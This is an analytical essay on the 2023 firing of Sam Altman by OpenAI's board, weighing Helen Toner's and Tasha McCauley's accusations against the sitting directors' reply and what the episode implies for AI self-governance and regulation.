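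But these reforms would not have stopped 97% of the staff from threatening to leave for Microsoft, and if the staff had left, the protected safety officers would have had nothing to supervise. Caputo accepted that structure might not be enough and that AI companies would need some external regulation even with his reforms. Tallarita (2024), a Harvard law professor, was more pessimistic. Writing about a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI, he argued that companies find it very hard to commit to a social purpose in a way anyone can enforce, and that relying on them to regulate themselves could be a "fatal mistake".

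Landemore and Tasioulas distrusted both company boards and the "sluggish bureaucracy" of the state, and made the more radical proposal that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. An assembly might well have more legitimacy than four directors who had chosen their own colleagues, but it would face the same threat of a walkout unless it had legal powers. Those powers would make it a public authority, and Toner and McCauley could then count it as a form of the regulation they wanted.

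### From a failed board to government action

Toner and McCauley needed to argue for regulation itself, because showing that companies cannot govern themselves does not show that governments can govern them better. Hart and Zingales took an interest in corporate governance partly because regulation cannot make companies pay for every harm they cause.

An argument that does not depend on OpenAI was available. Kolt (2024) points out that AI developers do not bear the harms that are spread thinly across society, and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. Economists make the same argument about pollution. If it is correct, even an AI company with an honest chief executive and a competent board would take too many risks, because most of the damage would fall on other people. OpenAI's charter was an attempt to make directors care about those people anyway, and the firing is evidence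 about how long such an attempt can last under pressure.

European politicians drew the same lesson from Altman's firing well before Toner and McCauley did. While Altman was still due to join Microsoft, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Fortune, 2023). Marietje Schaake, a former MEP, told GZERO Media that companies alone were neither legitimate nor the best suited to govern powerful AI. Her point about legitimacy would apply even if OpenAI's board had won, because nobody had elected its directors to decide on humanity's behalf.

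Toner and McCauley made their case for regulation largely by answering people who wanted very little of it. Lawmakers in Washington and investors in Silicon Valley were citing the internet of the 1990s, which grew quickly under light rules. Toner and McCauley replied that many leading AI scientists were openly worried about what they were building, whereas the engineers of the early internet had been optimistic. They also doubted that light regulation of the internet had turned out so well, given disinformation, the exploitation of children and a mental health crisis among the young, though they wrote only that it was less obvious that societies had struck the right balance. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, a summary of the essay, went further and blamed the lack of early rules for making these problems worse.

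Truth on the Market's *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet* (2026), a defense of the early internet, argues that critics rarely describe the better internet they think someone prevented. That's a good objection, and Toner and McCauley did not answer it. The piece also credits entrepreneurs with inventing many of the protections people now use, including encrypted connections and eBay's seller ratings. But a shop has a commercial reason to encrypt card numbers, because doing so gains it customers. Companies have less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, which is the kind of harm Kolt has in mind.

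Toner and McCauley also gave examples of regulation that had worked, including rules on seat belts, safe milk and accessible buildings. In these cases governments knew the hazard and could check whether a product met the standard. Regulators in 2024 knew much less about advanced AI, and Toner and McCauley's first suggestions, transparency requirements and incident tracking, were ways to learn more.

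Toner and McCauley acknowledged that badly designed rules might burden small companies and stifle competition. Large companies might also win regulatory "moats" that shut out newcomers, or capture the regulator altogether. They urged policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies. A month earlier, as Business Insider noted, the US Department of Homeland Security had announced a 22-member board to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet.

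Altman had called for regulation himself, and Toner and McCauley warned that his calls might be self-serving. Others had suspected the same after he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* argued that established companies often welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and that Altman's proposals would protect OpenAI from open-source rivals. Even if his motives were self-serving, a particular rule could still be good. A testing requirement, for example, could both benefit OpenAI and protect the public.

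The risk of regulatory capture is a problem for Toner and McCauley's argument, because the money they thought had overwhelmed OpenAI's board can also pay for lobbyists and hire officials away at higher pay. They could reply that a regulator's staff hold no shares in the companies they supervise, and that those companies' employees can't remove the regulator by threatening to resign. But companies sometimes threaten to move abroad, and those threats sometimes influence governments.

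## The TED AI Show interview of 28 May 2024

In their essay, Toner and McCauley accused Altman of undermining the board but described no incidents. Toner described several in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of Bilawal Sidhu's podcast The TED AI Show released two days later. The interview had been recorded a few weeks earlier and was mostly about AI policy. Her remarks on the firing take up only a few minutes, but a year later, in Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she still called this the most detailed interview she had been able to give on the subject.

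Toner said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Only some of her examples support the accusation of lying, the most serious of the three.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Toner's example of the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the headlines. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, and she repeated the claim under oath in 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Altman appeared to accept that this was true but not that it was important. He said that OpenAI had seen the launch as "low-key", that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releasing models.

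The evidence from the time mostly supports him. His announcement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release". *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical online review of her claims, quotes a report in The Atlantic that some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Toner's own paper of October 2023 described the launch similarly. OpenAI had also told the directors about its most powerful model. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner recalled seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, about nine months before its release.

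The launch is therefore weak evidence of deceit but better evidence of poor oversight, because The Atlantic also reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. Altman was probably not singling out the directors, but OpenAI had released a new product without telling the people responsible for putting the public first. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* argues that his silence would be serious if he had broken a clear rule about informing the board, and no such rule has become public. That is fair to Altman, but it doesn't explain why the directors hadn't made one.

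Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Entrepreneur described as a $175 million fund for early-stage AI companies. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned it, even though he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI had said in February 2024 that it put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to get started, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up control of it in April 2024.

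If OpenAI's explanation is correct, Altman owned the fund only on paper. OpenAI gave this explanation during an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when a false statement would have been risky. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* also found no public statement in which Altman denied any financial interest in OpenAI. He said publicly that he held no equity, which is a narrower claim. Toner may have been referring to what he told the directors in private.

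Even if OpenAI's version of the facts is right, Altman should have told the directors that he owned the fund. The board needed to know what each director owned to apply OpenAI's limits on directors' financial stakes, and Altman was the wrong person to decide that his ownership of the fund didn't count. That makes this omission more serious than the one about the ChatGPT launch, though Toner's account of it still describes a failure to disclose, which is not by itself a lie.

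### Safety processes and the attempt to remove Toner

Toner also said that Altman had, on multiple occasions, given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's small number of formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well the processes were working or what needed to change. This could be her most serious claim, since the board existed largely to make sure that OpenAI built AI responsibly. It is also her vaguest, because she did not name a process, give a date or repeat anything Altman had said. Altman could have passed on inaccurate information because someone had misinformed him.

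Marcus used this claim to argue that people were wrong to treat safety and trust as rival explanations for the firing. The two overlap here because a director who can't trust the person reporting on a safety review can't tell whether the review happened.

Her fourth example was Altman's reaction to her paper. She said that after it came out, he began lying to other directors to try to get her removed, but she did not say what the lie was. The New York Times had reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal reported, more mildly, that he had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* compares these reports and points out that only Toner made the accusation under her own name, and that the newspapers' anonymous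 sources could have been Toner and McCauley themselves. The directors had compared notes on their conversations with Altman but did not publish them.

A false report of McCauley's opinion could have had large consequences on a six-member board. Removing a director took four votes, so if Brockman sided with Altman, they needed two more. A director who thought McCauley had already agreed would have believed his own vote was decisive. With Toner gone, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have dismissed Altman by three votes to two, but only until the board appointed another of his supporters. If Altman did lie about McCauley, he was tampering with the board that was supposed to supervise him, which is much harder to excuse than forgetting to mention a product launch.

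Toner thought the press had "way overplayed" the paper and said its contents had nothing to do with the firing, though Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, wrote that matters came to a head after she published it. The directors were already talking seriously about whether to dismiss Altman by late October, when he tried to remove her. This makes it less likely that she voted against him out of revenge. But it also means the directors already distrusted Altman when they compared notes, so they may have been quick to read an ambiguous remark as a lie.

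### Complaints from two executives

Toner said that, mostly in October 2023, two executives began telling the directors about experiences with Altman they had not been comfortable sharing before. They said they could not trust him, described a toxic atmosphere and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and they saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. They also sent screenshots and other documents that Toner said showed him lying and manipulating people. She said both had since tried to play down what they told the board.

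The documents are the most important part of this claim, because they would not depend on anyone's memory. But the directors had not released them, so in May 2024 the public had only Toner's description of them.

The New York Times had reported in March that Murati and Sutskever had raised concerns about Altman with the board. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had approached the board "categorically false", although Sutskever was a board member himself. Murati's lawyer denied that she had approached the directors to get Altman fired or had supported their actions. Murati told OpenAI's staff that individual directors had asked her for feedback on Altman, and that she had told them nothing he did not already know.

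*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* treats Murati's account and Toner's as contradictory, assuming that Murati was one of the two executives. The accounts may conflict less than that, because Toner did not say that either executive had asked the directors to fire Altman or had approved of the decision. Someone can believe her boss is wrong for the job and still be appalled when the board removes him overnight without a plan. Murati's attempt to rehire Altman while she was interim chief executive fits that explanation, but it would also fit if she had never wanted him gone.

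If Sutskever was the other executive, he both supplied evidence against Altman and cast one of the four votes to dismiss him. The directors' case would then have less independent support than two executives outside the board would have given it. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the decision within three days.

*An evaluation* also discounts general complaints about toxic leadership, guessing that a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any large American company who would anonymously call their chief executive frightening and manipulative. That may be true, but a company's chief scientist and chief technology officer complaining to its directors in the same month, with documents, is different from five discontented employees complaining. *An evaluation* gives more weight to people who speak under their own names, such as Geoffrey Irving, who worked for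 Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote that Altman had always been nice to him, but had lied to him on various occasions and been deceptive and manipulative towards others.

### Excusable incidents and a damning pattern

Toner said Altman could offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each of these incidents, and she did not claim that any one of them justified firing him. But after years of this, the four directors stopped believing him, and she thought that made their position impossible. They relied on the chief executive as their "main source of information about the company". Directors who doubt something in a report normally ask management to explain it, but that doesn't help when they doubt the person explaining.

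A rough calculation shows how excusable incidents can add up. Suppose the directors initially saw a 10% chance that their chief executive habitually misled them, and that each incident was twice as likely under one who did as under one who was honest but careless. One incident would raise the probability to about 18%, which is hardly grounds for dismissal, but five would raise it to about 78%.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If each incident was only 1.1 times as likely under a dishonest chief executive as under an honest one, five incidents would raise the probability to 15%. The calculation also assumes that the incidents were independent and that the directors did not go looking for them, but people who already suspect someone tend to notice more. So Toner was right that a pattern can be damning when no single incident is, but a listener in 2024 could not tell how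 strong this pattern was.

She later acknowledged part of this difficulty, telling the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she would probably never be able to convey her perspective fully to outsiders, partly because of confidentiality and partly because it rested on so many small details. She told Cognitive Revolution that she was not holding back a more shocking secret. She also described as "totally false" the widely repeated story that a letter from employees about a research breakthrough called Q* had prompted the firing. Her case therefore has to be judged on incidents of roughly the kind she described, without assuming a graver offence that she could not reveal.

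The same difficulty helps to explain why the firing failed. Toner told Clearer Thinking that the more people have to accept a decision, the more obvious or egregious the reasons for it need to be. Directors who had dealt with Altman for years could act on many small incidents that had added up. The employees had not seen those incidents, and their open letter made clear that they wanted specific facts. Any single fact the directors gave them might have looked trivial. A chief executive could therefore make oversight impossible without doing anything bad enough to persuade the staff that he should go. Whatever the truth about Altman, any board that needs the staff's consent to make a dismissal last has this problem.

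But Toner's argument has a gap, because directors do not have to get most of their information from the chief executive. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors hires the outside auditors and can question them without management in the room. Those auditors check accounts, not the safety of AI models, but OpenAI's board could have hired outside experts to assess safety or asked the safety staff to report to it directly. Toner said the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes before the autumn of 2023, but she did not say what these were or why they had not worked. Her account shows that a board with no information sources of its own can't oversee a chief executive it distrusts. It leaves open whether a better-organised board could have had such sources.

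### Why the staff wanted Altman back

Sidhu asked why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. Toner first answered that employees had heard from early on that either Altman would return immediately "with no accountability" and a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She said she understood why many fell in line. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. But she said those two outcomes had never been the only options, and that the eventual settlement was neither.

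Toner was right about the settlement, which kept D'Angelo on the board, left Altman off it for a time and subjected him to an inquiry. But this doesn't show that the employees were wrong on 20 November. The settlement came after they had threatened to leave, and as *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* observes, their threat was the main reason the company faced destruction. Once most of their colleagues had signed the letter, the remaining employees could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. Toner did not say who had presented the choice to them in these terms, or whether that person knew it was false.

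Her second answer was that some employees were afraid. They had seen Altman retaliate against people for criticising him, she said, and worried that he would make their lives miserable if they opposed his return and he came back anyway. She later described this to Clearer Thinking as a collective action problem. As long as people expect a powerful person to stay in power, each is safer keeping quiet, so criticism that many share may never come out. Toner thought she could speak more openly than others because her career did not depend entirely on Silicon Valley.

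There was some evidence that people at OpenAI had reason to be careful. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees who broke a non-disparagement agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Hetzner reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, had given up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement, while Jacob Hilton, another former employee, had signed to keep his. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it.

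The agreements explain why former employees said so little, but they are weaker evidence about the people who signed the letter in November 2023. Those people still worked at OpenAI, and many of them may not have known about the provision. Toner did not estimate how many had signed out of fear. A secret ballot might have given some idea, but the employees signed by name, and their signatures do not show whether they acted out of fear or loyalty.

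### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner's third answer, that "this actually isn't a new problem for Sam", doesn't really explain why employees wanted him back. She was responding to the suggestion that the trouble came from the personalities on OpenAI's board, and argued that people at Altman's two previous workplaces had also objected to him.

She said that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman ran before he worked full-time at OpenAI, had fired him and that this had been "hushed up at the time". Her source seems to have been a Washington Post article from November 2023, in which three anonymous people said the firm had asked him to leave. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, had told The Wall Street Journal in December that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'". After the interview, Graham wrote that Altman had been running both organisations for several years. According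 to Graham, when OpenAI announced that Altman would lead its new for-profit subsidiary, Graham's wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman that if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham added that they would have been equally happy if Altman had chosen to stay and given up OpenAI.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* calls Toner's claim false and faults her for not checking it. Some readers of the review disagreed, pointing out that the Journal had reported that Y Combinator's leaders asked Altman to resign. They argued that someone who agrees to leave after an ultimatum has still lost his job. That's a reasonable point about the word "fired", but to show a pattern, Toner needed Altman to have lost the job because he was dishonest. On Graham's account, he lost it because he had two full-time jobs,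 which would be an ordinary reason for any employer. Unless Graham's account is wrong, Altman's departure from Y Combinator should not count as evidence against him, and the mistake is a reason to be more careful with the other things Toner repeated from press reports.

Toner said that the management team at Altman's first start-up, the location-based social network Loopt, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Her source was a December 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which attributed the requests to a group of senior employees. This allegation is closer to what OpenAI's directors complained about, but the report's sources were anonymous and described events more than ten years old. Loopt's board, with the support of its investors at Sequoia, kept Altman in charge until it sold the company in 2012. Those directors may have thought the complaints were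 unfounded, or decided that he was worth keeping anyway.

### From the firing to regulation

Sidhu connected the firing to the need for regulation much more directly than Toner did. He introduced the episode by saying that OpenAI's story showed why trusting technology companies to govern themselves might not go well, and why "we need external rules and regulations". After Toner described the firing, he suggested that it showed that "trying to do good and regulating yourself isn't enough", and proposed that they talk about regulation. Toner replied, "Great. Let's do it," and gave reasons for regulation that had nothing to do with OpenAI, such as the use of AI in decisions about loans and parole.

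Toner had made the connection herself in The Economist. In the interview, though, her evidence about Altman was almost entirely about honesty, and she mentioned money only as one of several motives the employees might have had. Similarly, in her 2025 conversation with Clearer Thinking, it was the host, Spencer Greenberg, who suggested that market forces might be too strong for good corporate governance. Toner agreed that they were "a big underlying issue", especially while AI companies needed investors to pay for enormous data centres, then turned to the difficulty of getting many people to agree that someone should go, which she said was not specific to markets.

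The interview therefore supports the essay's conclusion about profit less than it supports a different argument for regulation. If directors can't check what a chief executive tells them, a law would help if it required the company to disclose the same information to someone who can punish it for lying. Later in the episode, Toner said which policies she was most excited about, and they were mostly ways of getting more information out of AI companies.

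Altman responded that week at a United Nations conference on AI. He said he disagreed with Toner's "recollection of events" but believed that she genuinely cared about AGI turning out well, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*. He declined to give a "line-by-line refutation". Sidhu had sent Altman a transcript before the episode came out and invited him to comment, but Taylor replied instead, and Sidhu read his reply at the end of the show.

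## The sitting directors' reply of 30 May 2024

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers answered the former directors in The Economist on 30 May 2024, four days after Toner and McCauley's essay appeared there. They rejected the essay's account of events at OpenAI but agreed that AI needs effective regulation, as Kachwala reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. Both sides therefore supported government regulation, but they disagreed about what the firing proved and whether OpenAI's internal governance worked.

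### What Taylor and Summers argued

Taylor had already responded on 28 May, when Sidhu ended The TED AI Show by reading a statement in which Taylor expressed disappointment that Toner kept returning to the subject. He gave two reasons for moving on. An extensive review by an independent board committee, working with WilmerHale, had found that the previous directors did not act out of concern about safety, and more than 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman to return and for the directors to resign.

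In The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims. They pointed out that the previous board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission an outside review from WilmerHale. They said they had carefully considered the "ample input" both women gave the firm. This was an effective reply to anyone who thought the new directors had ignored their predecessors.

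The sitting directors wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently cooperative with his senior managers. They answered Toner's complaint about ChatGPT by saying that OpenAI had released it as a research project and had built it on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

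The rest of the reply concerned safety and regulation. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), Taylor and Summers cited OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House and the board's Safety and Security Committee, formed that week. They added that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that they also mentioned his place on the Department of Homeland Security's advisory board.

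Together these points make a reasonable case. Four directors removed Altman in a hurry, without asking him to answer their concerns. Outside lawyers then examined the episode far more thoroughly than the directors had, and found neither a safety emergency nor conduct that obliged the board to act. Nearly all of Altman's employees wanted him back, and two experienced outsiders who worked with him for the next six months had no complaints. If all this is right, one board made a bad decision and a better board replaced it without a regulator's help.

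### The same facts on both sides

The two pairs of directors agreed on most of the facts they discussed. For example, Taylor and Summers did not say that OpenAI had told the previous board about ChatGPT, and Toner herself had said in December 2023 that safety was not the reason for the firing. They disagreed mostly about how much each fact mattered.

| Fact | How the former directors used it | How the sitting directors used it |
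|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale's review | OpenAI had published few specifics from it | It was thorough and found that safety had not led to the firing |
| The employees' letter | Toner said staff believed the company would otherwise collapse, and that some feared Altman | Taylor said over 95% of staff had wanted Altman back |
| Altman's dealings with directors | He had misled the previous board for years | He had been open with the new board for six months |
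| The launch of ChatGPT | The directors learned about it on Twitter | It was a research project built on an existing model |
| OpenAI's safety work | Senior safety staff had left since Altman's return | The board had formed a new safety committee |
| Altman's calls for regulation | They might be self-serving | They showed that OpenAI supported effective rules |

The sitting and former directors also agreed less about regulation than they appeared to. Business Insider quotes Taylor and Summers as supporting effective regulation of "artificial general intelligence", which nobody had built in 2024. Read literally, this would not have covered ChatGPT or any other product then on sale. Altman had backed some form of regulation since 2015 and more recently favoured an international agency, but he had also said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach".

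In February 2024, Altman had suggested a "regulatory sandbox", where people could experiment with AI and write rules after seeing what went well and badly. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to start building effective rules immediately. All four directors could support "effective regulation" and still disagree about when it should begin and what it should require.

### What the review ruled out

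Taylor and Summers relied most on one sentence from OpenAI's March summary of the review. According to that sentence, the firing did not arise from concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers and business partners.

Toner had accused Altman of misleading the board. Some online readers of the reply quickly noticed that the sentence's list of people who might have received misleading statements omits the directors. WilmerHale could therefore have written the same sentence even if it had confirmed every incident Toner described.

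The next sentence of OpenAI's summary gives the actual reason, a breakdown in the relationship and a "loss of trust" between the directors and Altman. Taylor had told reporters in March that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024). He and Summers did not mention the loss of trust in May, and Marcus complained that they had left out the most important part of the review. Marcus also noted that they never used the word "candor" and wrote about trust only in connection with software.

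Taylor and Summers also stretched the finding when they wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. The sentence they quoted in support was about why the directors had acted, not whether anything at OpenAI required them to act. If a hospital's trustees dismissed its director for hiding the accounts, investigators could confirm that this was their reason without showing that the hospital was safe.

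Marcus called this a straw man, because the previous board had never said that an immediate safety problem led to the firing. He is mostly right, but Toner and McCauley had defended the firing in an essay about the dangers of unregulated AI and had accused Altman of weakening the board's oversight of internal safety procedures. Many readers could have concluded that the directors had discovered something dangerous. Taylor and Summers had good reason to correct that impression, though doing so did not answer the charge of dishonesty.

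A problem that reviewers label "trust" can also be a safety problem. For example, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati later testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" better supports Taylor and Summers. One online commenter argued that lying to the board would surely mandate removal, so the lawyers had probably found no evidence that Altman lied. That is a fair inference if WilmerHale applied so strict a standard, but OpenAI never published the standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was very critical of Altman, thought directors must consider dismissing a CEO who lies to them about something important, but are obliged to dismiss him only if he lied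 to gain control of the board.

By Mowshowitz's standard, WilmerHale could have found that Altman had told several ordinary lies and still concluded that the directors were free to keep him. It could hardly have concluded this if it had established that he had tried to remove Toner by lying about McCauley's opinion. Its finding is therefore some evidence against Toner's most serious example, unless the lawyers were more lenient than Mowshowitz or thought the evidence was unclear.

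The finding is also compatible with a long series of small deceptions. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman for The New Yorker. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found an accumulation of detailed patterns of behaviour rather than a single "smoking gun", and that they had also spoken to many people who defended him. Reasonable directors could disagree about whether to dismiss him over such a record. If WilmerHale saw something similar, its conclusion makes sense.

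Taylor's podcast statement contradicted nothing Toner had said. Mowshowitz went too far in treating this as near-corroboration, because companies often have legal reasons not to argue about individual incidents in public, and because Taylor and Summers explicitly rejected the former directors' claims two days later. But they did not answer the claims one by one, and the only incident they discussed was the launch of ChatGPT.

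The sitting directors also asked readers to treat the matter as closed because WilmerHale had examined it thoroughly. A court can reasonably ask people to accept its verdict, partly because it usually publishes its reasons and a higher court can correct it. OpenAI had published a six-paragraph summary of the review, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor and Summers had chosen the lawyers. This doesn't show that the review was wrong, but Toner had no obvious reason to stop talking about incidents that the summary never mentioned.

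### Six months with a new board

Taylor and Summers's praise for Altman was the only new evidence in the reply. They were in a good position to judge him, since they described nearly daily contact with the company, far more than most outside directors have. They presumably heard from people other than Altman. If he was still creating a toxic culture among his senior managers, two attentive directors should have noticed some sign of it within six months.

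This is much weaker evidence of how he had treated the previous board. Altman had just briefly lost his job over doubts about his candour with directors. For about half of those six months, WilmerHale was investigating him on behalf of a committee that Taylor and Summers led. Almost anyone would have been forthcoming in that position, including a person who had spent years misleading the previous directors.

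Another reader of the reply made a similar objection and thought Taylor and Summers would have been more persuasive if they had said how Altman explained the old incidents, whether they believed him, and what he thought he should have done differently. Alternatively, the reader suggested, they could have said that they had seen nothing worrying so far and would keep watching. Their statement told readers little about their own judgment of the allegations.

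Directors also have trouble judging how forthcoming a chief executive is, because they would need to know what he has left out. If they depend mainly on him for information, they will miss what he doesn't know as well as what he hides. Altman said, for example, that he had not known about the provision that put departing employees' equity at risk. If that is true, he could not have warned Taylor and Summers about it.

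Even so, their experience supports one part of the sitting directors' case. If Altman was more open with directors after November 2023, the firing, the review or closer attention from the board may have changed his behaviour. That would be a success for self-governance, but Taylor and Summers could not easily claim it, because it would suggest that the previous directors had reason to complain.

### What the staff's support shows

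The 95% figure is accurate, and it is good evidence that employees thought Altman was the right person to run OpenAI, or at least much better than the alternatives available that week. The support of senior leaders is especially relevant because they worked closely with him, and people don't usually campaign for the return of an abusive manager.

But the signatures are poor evidence about whether Altman was honest with the board. Most employees had never attended a board meeting and could not have known what he had told the directors. Sutskever, who did know, voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and signed the letter on Monday. His signature shows that someone could seriously doubt Altman and still want him back once the company's survival was at risk.

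The signatories also had other job offers. Microsoft had offered jobs to all OpenAI employees, which Fortune (2023) credited with forcing the board to act. Marc Benioff, who ran Salesforce, also publicly promised to hire any OpenAI employee immediately at matching pay. Employees still had their OpenAI shares to worry about, but their salaries were fairly safe, which made the threat to leave more believable and easier to sign.

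A more basic problem with using staff support to defend OpenAI's governance is that the directors were supposed to protect the public, including from decisions that employees might like. A bank's traders may be devoted to a manager who hides losses from the board, but their devotion is not a reason for the board to keep him. If a chief executive stays in office whenever enough of the staff want him to, he answers to people he hires, pays and promotes.

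Toner and McCauley could therefore use the same figure as evidence that OpenAI's board could not do its job under pressure. Much of that pressure came from nearly the entire workforce threatening to walk out. Taylor cited the figure to show that the board had chosen badly, and it may well support both claims.

### ChatGPT and the new safety committee

Taylor and Summers explained that OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a research project, which is a plausible reason why nobody thought to tell the board. Marcus replied that GPT-3.5 had been a tool for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product that gave a misleading impression of being human. He thought the board should have known it was coming. His argument is a good reason for informing the directors, but it doesn't show that the omission was deliberate. Mowshowitz, who generally accepted Toner's account, considered the omission a serious failure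 of process, but not egregious on its own.

Taylor and Summers answered only the easiest of Toner's four examples. They did not discuss Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund, the inaccurate information he had allegedly given about safety processes, or his alleged lies to other directors. A writer for Fortune (2024) thought the claim about safety processes, if true, was enough to make the firing unsurprising.

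OpenAI had announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, the day the podcast came out. In the announcement, OpenAI (2024) described its models as "industry-leading on both capabilities and safety". The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. The board would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted.

Taylor chaired the committee, whose other members were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Altman and five of OpenAI's technical and policy experts. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company. OpenAI promised to consult outside experts, including former cybersecurity officials. The committee could improve how OpenAI tested its models, because the people who knew most about the tests sat on it. It was much less suited to catching a chief executive who misreported safety matters, because the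 chief executive was a member and the committee could only recommend changes.

OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. In September 2024 it made the committee independent and gave it the power to delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. This change is evidence that a company can voluntarily correct a weak safeguard, but also that the safeguard Taylor and Summers cited in May was weak.

Jan Leike had disputed OpenAI's reputation for safety less than two weeks before the reply. He had led the superalignment team with Sutskever and resigned in May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. According to Hetzner, Leike had concluded that management did not intend to give his team the resources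 it had promised. He joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic on the day OpenAI announced the new committee.

Leike's team researched how to control future AI systems, while the committee reviewed the company's procedures. Even an excellent committee would therefore not have made up for the lost research, although Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, presented it as a replacement for the team OpenAI had dismantled. Leike was comparing OpenAI with what he thought it ought to do, so the company could still have been ahead of its competitors on safety. But his complaint is evidence about self-governance in particular, because nobody outside OpenAI could make it give its own researchers the computing power it had promised them.

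### Whether the new arrangements worked

Many people with no stake in defending Altman's record still blamed the previous directors. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, written soon after Altman's return, concluded that the directors' silence had doomed them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, was more generous than many of his colleagues. He thought the directors had meant well and did not deserve hatred or ostracism. In his opinion, the problems with Altman were not severe enough to justify firing him, though this had not been obvious. But he thought that once the directors had decided to fire Altman, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation.

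Mowshowitz disagreed with Achiam about Altman but not about the explanation. He could not understand why the directors, who had discussed the decision for weeks, had not got written statements from the two executives who complained. Marcus thought the directors had acted in good faith, and took their willingness to step down and let Altman return as proof that they had wanted the company to survive.

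Other critics thought the directors were the wrong people for the job. Khosla wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the wrong boards can damage companies, and that a "fancy" title such as Toner's at Georgetown could give a false sense of understanding how innovation works. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, so he was not neutral. The nonprofit board also had to restrain the company when necessary, which takes different knowledge from building one. Still, directors with more experience of running companies might have predicted the walkout.

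These criticisms help Taylor and Summers defend Altman, but OpenAI's self-governance performed badly in 2023 whether or not the former directors were right to dismiss him. If they were right, a working system would have made the dismissal last. If they were wrong, the system let four people bring a company worth tens of billions of dollars close to collapse with no warning and no proper inquiry.

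Taylor and Summers could reply that they were defending the system that replaced it. Platformer pointed out that the previous directors had achieved something, since the settlement kept Altman and Brockman off the board for a time and required an independent investigation. By May 2024 the board was larger and more experienced, and the company had new conflict-of-interest rules and an anonymous hotline. The new board was probably better at noticing trouble and much less likely to fire someone on impulse.

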